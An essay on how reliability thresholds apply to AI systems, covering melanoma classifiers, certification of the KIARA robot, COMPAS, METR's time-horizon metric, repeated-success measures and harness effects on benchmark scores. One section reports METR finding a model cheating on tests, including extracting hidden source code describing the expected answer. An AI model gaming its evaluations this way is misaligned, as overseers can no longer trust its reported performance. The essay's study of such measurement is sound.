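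One kind of mistake is often worse than the other. Suppose a program looks for melanoma in photographs of skin, and missing a melanoma is 49 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. If the probability of melanoma is *p*, a biopsy is the better choice when 49*p* > 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 2%. If missing a melanoma were only four times as bad, the threshold would be 20%. A program that outputs only "melanoma" or "no melanoma" has one such threshold built in, so its makers have decided, perhaps without noticing, how bad one mistake is relative to the other.

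Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists needn't accept hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let others weigh the consequences. The makers of the melanoma program could do the same by showing doctors the probability. Rudner had already argued against this proposal, saying that a scientist who reports a probability still accepts the claim that the probability has that value.

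Under Jeffrey's proposal, the makers no longer have to make the most obvious value judgement, but they still have to make others. In 2000, Heather Douglas discussed scientists who examined slides of rat liver for signs of cancer caused by dioxins. Some slides were unclear, and whether the scientists counted them as cancerous affected how dangerous the dioxins appeared. Makers of learned systems face the same problem when experts disagree about a training image. If they label every doubtful mole "melanoma", the system will give higher probabilities of melanoma, and a doctor who sees only a figure of 3% cannot tell that this choice raised it.

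### The person and the system together

Schmidt and Blatt apply these ideas to computational reliabilism, Durán and Formanek's theory of when people can trust computer results. They think the theory overlooks the person who uses the system and doesn't explain how reliable a process has to be. Their example is a robot, from the German research project KIARA, that helps emergency services explore places that may contain radioactive material. Hundreds of developers may have contributed to its software. A police officer who steers the robot through a suspected bomb laboratory has to decide whether to believe what appears on the screen.

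Suppose the screen reads "door, 100%". An inexperienced officer may conclude that the object is certainly a door, while someone who knows the software's limits will be more cautious. The same output can therefore lead to reliable beliefs in one person and unreliable beliefs in another. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that justified belief depends on the reliability of the whole process, including the user's interpretation. The machine's own accuracy is a separate measure, but it still matters because the user's beliefs depend heavily on it. They cite Steyvers and Kumar, who found that people often have incomplete or distorted ideas of how an AI system works, and so trust it too much or too little.

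The image reader example supports them. If the required level is 95%, a user forms her beliefs reliably when she ignores the labels of rare images, but not when she accepts every label. Testing the reader without its users could not reveal this difference.

Schmidt and Blatt argue that if pragmatic encroachment is correct, the threshold for calling a process reliable rises with the moral stakes. For a medical diagnosis or a radiation map, the share of true beliefs must be very high. A single figure may also be too crude, since false alarms and missed dangers can differ in seriousness, and errors may affect some social groups more than others. They add that higher stakes also call for better reasons, so someone who relies on a radiation map should be able to defend doing so more fully than someone who relies on a translation on holiday.

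Most of this advice holds even if encroachment is false. A purist can say that the radiation map's reliability is fixed, and is high enough for planning a training exercise but not for sending people into a contaminated room. This wording seems clearer, because the map doesn't make more mistakes when the stakes rise. Purists reject only the further claim that the officer's belief loses its justification when more depends on it.

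Schmidt and Blatt then ask how an ordinary user could find out whether the threshold is met. She usually can't judge the software, and choosing a trustworthy expert is hard for a non-expert. They therefore give the main role to certifiers, institutions that assess systems by recognised standards and under the scrutiny of other experts. They think people in liberal democracies can generally trust such institutions, because free speech lets people expose misconduct.

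A certifier needs a "construction model" from the developers. It lists the system's main parts and how they interact, the important design choices, the problems the developers expect in use and what they have done about them. So computational reliabilism still needs some openness about how systems work, even though it was meant for systems that nobody can fully follow. A certifier should also examine people using the system, perhaps in something like a clinical trial, and make sure that users receive training. The KIARA map, for example, detects radiation from solid objects, but in a contaminated laboratory some of the radiation may come from other sources. Gamma rays can also mask alpha or beta rays, and the map doesn't show this. An officer who hasn't learned these limits may believe that a dangerous room is safe.

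Certification makes the user's task easier, but she still needs a reason to trust the certifier, whose good reputation may rest on tests of older and simpler machines. A certificate also applies to a particular version of a system, used by people with particular training. If the developers update the software or an untrained officer takes the controls, the process in use is no longer the one the certifier assessed.

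### Whether reliability can justify using a system

Even a certified system may be wrong to use. In *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, Smart, James and colleagues (2020) argue that people who rely on learned systems they cannot explain are in practice reliabilists, and that this is a reasonable attitude to belief. In an example they borrow from Richard Feldman, an expert birdwatcher correctly identifies a pink-spotted flycatcher but can't say exactly how she recognised it. Her method is still reliable, and they think the same is true of a well-trained bird classifier.

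Smart and colleagues deny that this is enough when a decision may seriously harm someone. Their main example is COMPAS, a program whose risk scores are meant to predict whether prisoners will commit another crime. Officials use these scores when deciding whether to release them. Smart and colleagues argue that such a decision must be open to challenge and to revision in the light of new facts, and that someone must be answerable for it. A prisoner can't argue with the program or tell it about special circumstances. A score may accurately reflect how often people in a group of 10,000 similar prisoners are arrested again, but it doesn't explain why this prisoner would be. They therefore want a "moral wrapper" of human procedures around the program, so that people can contest its outputs and hold its makers and users responsible.

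A reliabilist can accept nearly all of this. Process reliabilism is a theory of justified belief, and it doesn't imply that a justified belief about someone makes it right to detain him. The argument works better against officials who treat a program's accuracy as a complete defence of their decisions.

Kathryn could have contested her NarxCare score without knowing how the program calculated it, by showing that some of the prescriptions were for her pets. So the claim that an opaque program leaves no room for challenge is also too strong. The proposed wrapper relies on such challenges being possible, since it surrounds the program with procedures and leaves its inner workings unchanged. The complaint about group statistics would apply equally to a parole officer who judged prisoners by their age and record. It resembles the Blue Bus case, in which most people refuse to hold a company liable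 just because of its share of the buses.

Some of what Smart and colleagues ask for would also improve reliability. If prisoners can correct false records, fewer decisions will rest on errors, so a reliabilist who assesses the whole procedure also has reason to want appeals. But the benefit depends on how people conduct the appeals, because a reviewer who approves every score corrects no errors, and one who overrules scores on a hunch may replace right answers with wrong ones.

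The right to a hearing doesn't seem to depend entirely on accuracy, however. Suppose careful trials showed that appeals never changed the share of correct decisions. Many people would still think a prisoner should be able to hear the case against him and answer it. Raising the cost *c* in the cost rule can't account for this, because it only makes officials withhold more scores. It does nothing for a prisoner whose score is still high enough to use, and his claim to a hearing would be just as strong if the score were right.

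## Success rates as thresholds for AI agents

An AI agent is a learned system that carries out a task in many steps. Most agents are language models connected to tools, such as a web browser or a company's booking system. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, chooses a success rate, such as 50%, and estimates how long a task can be before an agent's success rate falls below it. METR calls this length the agent's time horizon. The makers of the image reader worked in the opposite direction, choosing a set of images and then measuring how often the reader was right.

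### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a skilled person about a second and the longest about 30 hours. One three-second task is to pick out the shell script from four file names, and one eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster. Kwa and colleagues timed experienced people on most of the tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Each agent then attempted each task about eight times, and they fitted a curve to its results:

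*P*(success) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

Here *t* is the time the task takes people. The researchers choose *h* and *β* for each agent so that the curve comes as close as possible to its actual successes and failures. If *t* equals *h*, the exponent is 0 and the probability of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The larger *β* is, the more steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any other success rate *p*:

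*t* = *h* × ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^(1/*β*)

A time horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can manage, but people often mistake it for how long an agent can work on its own. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The time horizon also depends on which people the researchers time. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some repairs to METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81.

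### From 50% to 99%

On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, which is almost eleven times shorter. For earlier models, Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter. Because this factor varies, the choice of success rate can change which agent looks better. For example, an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon a quarter as long, or 30 minutes, would rank below Opus 4.5 at 50% but slightly above it at 80%.

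The two figures for Opus 4.5 lie on one curve, with a *β* of about 0.58. The table extends that curve to higher success rates, only for illustration.

| Success rate | Time horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | METR's estimate |
| 80% | 27 min | METR's estimate |
| 90% | about 7 min | Extrapolation |
| 95% | about 2 min | Extrapolation |
| 99% | about 7 seconds | Extrapolation |

The last row shouldn't be read as a finding about Opus 4.5. At 99.9%, the same formula gives about an eighth of a second, which is less time than anyone needs to read a question. The formula also fits poorly with Kwa and colleagues' results on short tasks. Two older models, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded on 100% (after rounding) of the tasks that take people 30 seconds or less. Success then dropped suddenly on tasks longer than a minute, and a curve with only two adjustable numbers can't follow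 such a drop.

To measure a 99% horizon directly, researchers would need a very large set of tasks with almost no scoring errors. If faults made just two of the 170 tasks impossible, a perfect agent would score 98.8%. Small errors also affect the horizon far more at high success rates. For Opus 4.5, lowering the required success rate from 51% to 50% lengthens the horizon by about 7%, while lowering it from 99% to 98% more than triples it. METR adds that the tasks would have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to measure how long people take on them.

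### Whether 50% is the right level

The psychologist Gary Marcus has objected that a 50% success rate is little evidence of dependable performance. METR uses that threshold mainly because the available tasks don't support precise estimates at much higher rates. It also expects horizons at higher rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at nearly the same pace, doubling every 207 and 204 days in the original paper.

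This is a good reason for using the 50% horizon to compare models over time, but it doesn't answer Marcus's objection. By the cost rule, a 50% chance of success is high enough only if the loss from a failure is no greater than the gain from a success. The 80% horizon also stays behind the 50% horizon if both grow at the same rate. If it remains one eleventh as long and both double every seven months, it reaches any given length about two years after the 50% horizon does. The delay is about ten months if both double every 89 days, the rate METR (2026) measured for models released since 2024.

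The kind of task may matter as much as the success rate. Kwa and colleagues checked their longer tasks for 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources or the need to coordinate with others in real time. Each additional feature lowered agents' success by about 8 percentage points, after allowing for task length. One of the paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), warns that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

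METR has revised its horizon estimates more than once. In January 2026 it enlarged its task set from 170 to 228, and its estimate of the 50% horizon for Opus 4.5 rose to 5 hours 20 minutes. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its curve fitting had lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The estimates are especially weak for long tasks, because METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the enlarged set. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours and warned that its current tasks give unreliable results above that length.

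### What counts as a success

A success rate also depends on which attempts the evaluator counts as successes. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. By cheating, METR means exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's 50% horizon depends heavily on how METR scores such attempts.

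| Scoring of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally scores cheating as failure. This suits someone who wants an agent to do the work as instructed, but it may underestimate what the model could have done honestly, because some of those attempts might have succeeded without cheating. Excluding the attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, and the resulting interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. Counting them as successes credits the model for finding answers to the test rather than for doing the tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

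### Two ways to be right 80% of the time

Two agents can have the same average and still be reliable in very different ways. Suppose that a patchy agent always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest, while an erratic agent has an 80% chance of success on every task, independently each time. If each attempts every task eight times, the expected results are:

| | Patchy agent | Erratic agent |
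|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| Tasks on which all eight attempts succeed | 80% | 17% |
| Tasks on which at least one attempt succeeds | 80% | Over 99.99% |

The 17% figure is 0.8^8. A user of the patchy agent can learn which tasks to give it and then rely on it completely for those. She can't do this with the erratic agent, because its success rate is the same for every type of task. For the same reason, the generality problem makes no difference here.

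Trying again helps only with the erratic agent, and only if the user can recognise a good result and a bad one can be undone. If the agent refunds the wrong customer, for example, refunding the right one on a second attempt doesn't recover the money.

Real agents combine both patterns. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had results that varied between attempts on the rest.

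### Measuring repeated success

In 2024 Yao and colleagues introduced pass^*k* along with τ-bench, a test in which agents handle customer-service requests. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) defines pass^*k* as the probability that *k* independent attempts at a task all succeed. If each attempt has the same probability *p* of success, pass^*k* is *p*^*k*. Researchers usually average pass^*k* over many tasks with different values of *p*. This average is at least the *k*th power of the average success rate, and it is much higher when an agent's failures are concentrated in certain tasks.

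Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 507 office tasks, such as changing a hotel booking, updating an insurance claim or granting an employee access to software. The agent talked to a simulated customer or employee and worked on a fresh copy of the company's records. A program then checked whether the agent had made every required change to the records and no others. Each model attempted every task 20 times.

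| Model | Average success | Tasks on which all 20 attempts succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average, but Astra is much closer to the patchy agent. About 80% of Astra's successful attempts were on tasks that it completed every time, compared with 31% for Kimi-K3. Qwen3.8-27B completed 89% of the tasks at least once, and on more than three quarters of all the tasks it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. None of the four is purely erratic, since an agent with the same average but an equal chance of success on every task would have completed less than 0.1% of the tasks 20 times in a row.

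At the top of the table, Opus 5 leads Astra by 8 points on average success but by less than one point on repeated success. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns against ranking models on differences of a few points without estimating the statistical uncertainty, so the gap in repeated success doesn't show that either model is more dependable.

Averages over all 507 tasks also hide differences between kinds of work. Opus 5 succeeded in 81% of its attempts at retail tasks but only 50% of those at travel bookings. Some of the variation between attempts may come from the simulated customers, whose replies can differ from one attempt to the next. This hardly matters to a company, because real customers vary too, but it means the figures don't isolate the model's own inconsistency.

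A failed attempt doesn't always mean that a model lacks the ability. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested 12 models on 73 aircraft emergencies, with three attempts at each. In 31% of the combinations of model and emergency, some attempts succeeded and others failed. When a model left out a required step, researchers checked whether it had carried out that step in another attempt at the same emergency. For 10 of the 12 models, it had done so in more than half of these cases. In a real emergency, however, a pilot needs the model to include the step on the first attempt.

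### Consistency and predictability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure reliability separately from average success. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of 165 general research tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The original airline set had 50 tasks, but they left out 24 in which other researchers had found errors. Some tests are therefore far less accurate than they would need to be to measure a 99% horizon.

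They define an agent's consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the fraction of attempts that succeed. This is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The patchy agent would score 1 and the erratic agent 0.36. An agent that failed at everything would also score 1, so the measure is useful only alongside the success rate.

Consistency was low for all the models, even though the researchers had turned off deliberate randomness wherever the settings allowed it. Small differences in how computers carry out the calculations can still change what an agent does. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of approaching a task. Many models were also sensitive to harmless changes in how an instruction was worded, although most handled simulated tool faults well.

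Rabanser and colleagues also asked each agent, after it had finished a task, how confident it was that it had succeeded. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on the customer-service tasks but not on the research tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. A user of an erratic agent needs discrimination most, because if the agent's stated confidence separated its failed attempts from its successful ones, she could accept the successful ones and have a person check the others.

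They conclude that two years of rapid progress in ability brought only small improvements in reliability. This conclusion depends partly on what they count as reliability. Their overall score gives equal weight to consistency, predictability and robustness, and an agent's consistency score falls if its costs vary or if it takes different routes to the same correct result. An auditor may care about the route, but someone who only wants a booking changed probably doesn't.

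Other results suggest that the link between consistency and success also depends on which actions vary. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) compared repeated runs of agents that call software tools. The agents were more consistent in which tools they used and in what order (0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1) than in the details they entered (0.69). Where the order was highly consistent, 90% of the results were correct, compared with 61% where it was not. Variation in the details had no clear connection with success. Easy tasks may produce both consistent steps and correct results, so these findings don't show that making an agent repeat the same steps would make it more accurate.

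On some tasks, consistency has improved quickly. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) ran two OpenAI models three times on each of a set of cases that require an agent to find the root cause of a fault. The share of cases solved on some attempts but not all was 32–36% with GPT-5.6 Luna and 7–8% with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. The share solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher with Sol, so most of the gain was in consistency. This counts against any general claim that more capable models are no more reliable, but three attempts are too few to reveal rare failures.

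### The model and its set-up

To act as an agent, a language model needs a program, often called a harness, that passes it information, carries out the actions it selects and determines which information from earlier steps it can use. Changing the harness can change the agent's success rate as much as changing the model.

The clearest example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goal the player has to work out. The score depends partly on how many actions the player uses, so it isn't simply the share of games completed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) gives a best score of 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and compresses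 long histories, using features that OpenAI designed.

The two best scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons, but the difference remains when that setting is the same.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning changes Astra's score a lot with the Standard harness and very little with the Provider Adapter. With a threshold of 90%, Astra passes at every reasoning setting in one column and fails at every setting in the other. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the features its maker built for it, so neither column is the one true score.

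Comparisons mislead when the scores come from different harnesses. OpenAI had already reported in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that preserved reasoning and compressed histories greatly raised GPT-5.6 Sol's scores. Yet when Astra appeared, many reports compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, and admits that TNW had made the same comparison. With the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

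For a process reliabilist, then, the process that produces an agent's result includes the harness. A company that connects Astra to its own booking system, with its own tools and instructions, is using a different process from the two that ARC Prize tested, so it needs to measure the success rate of its own process.
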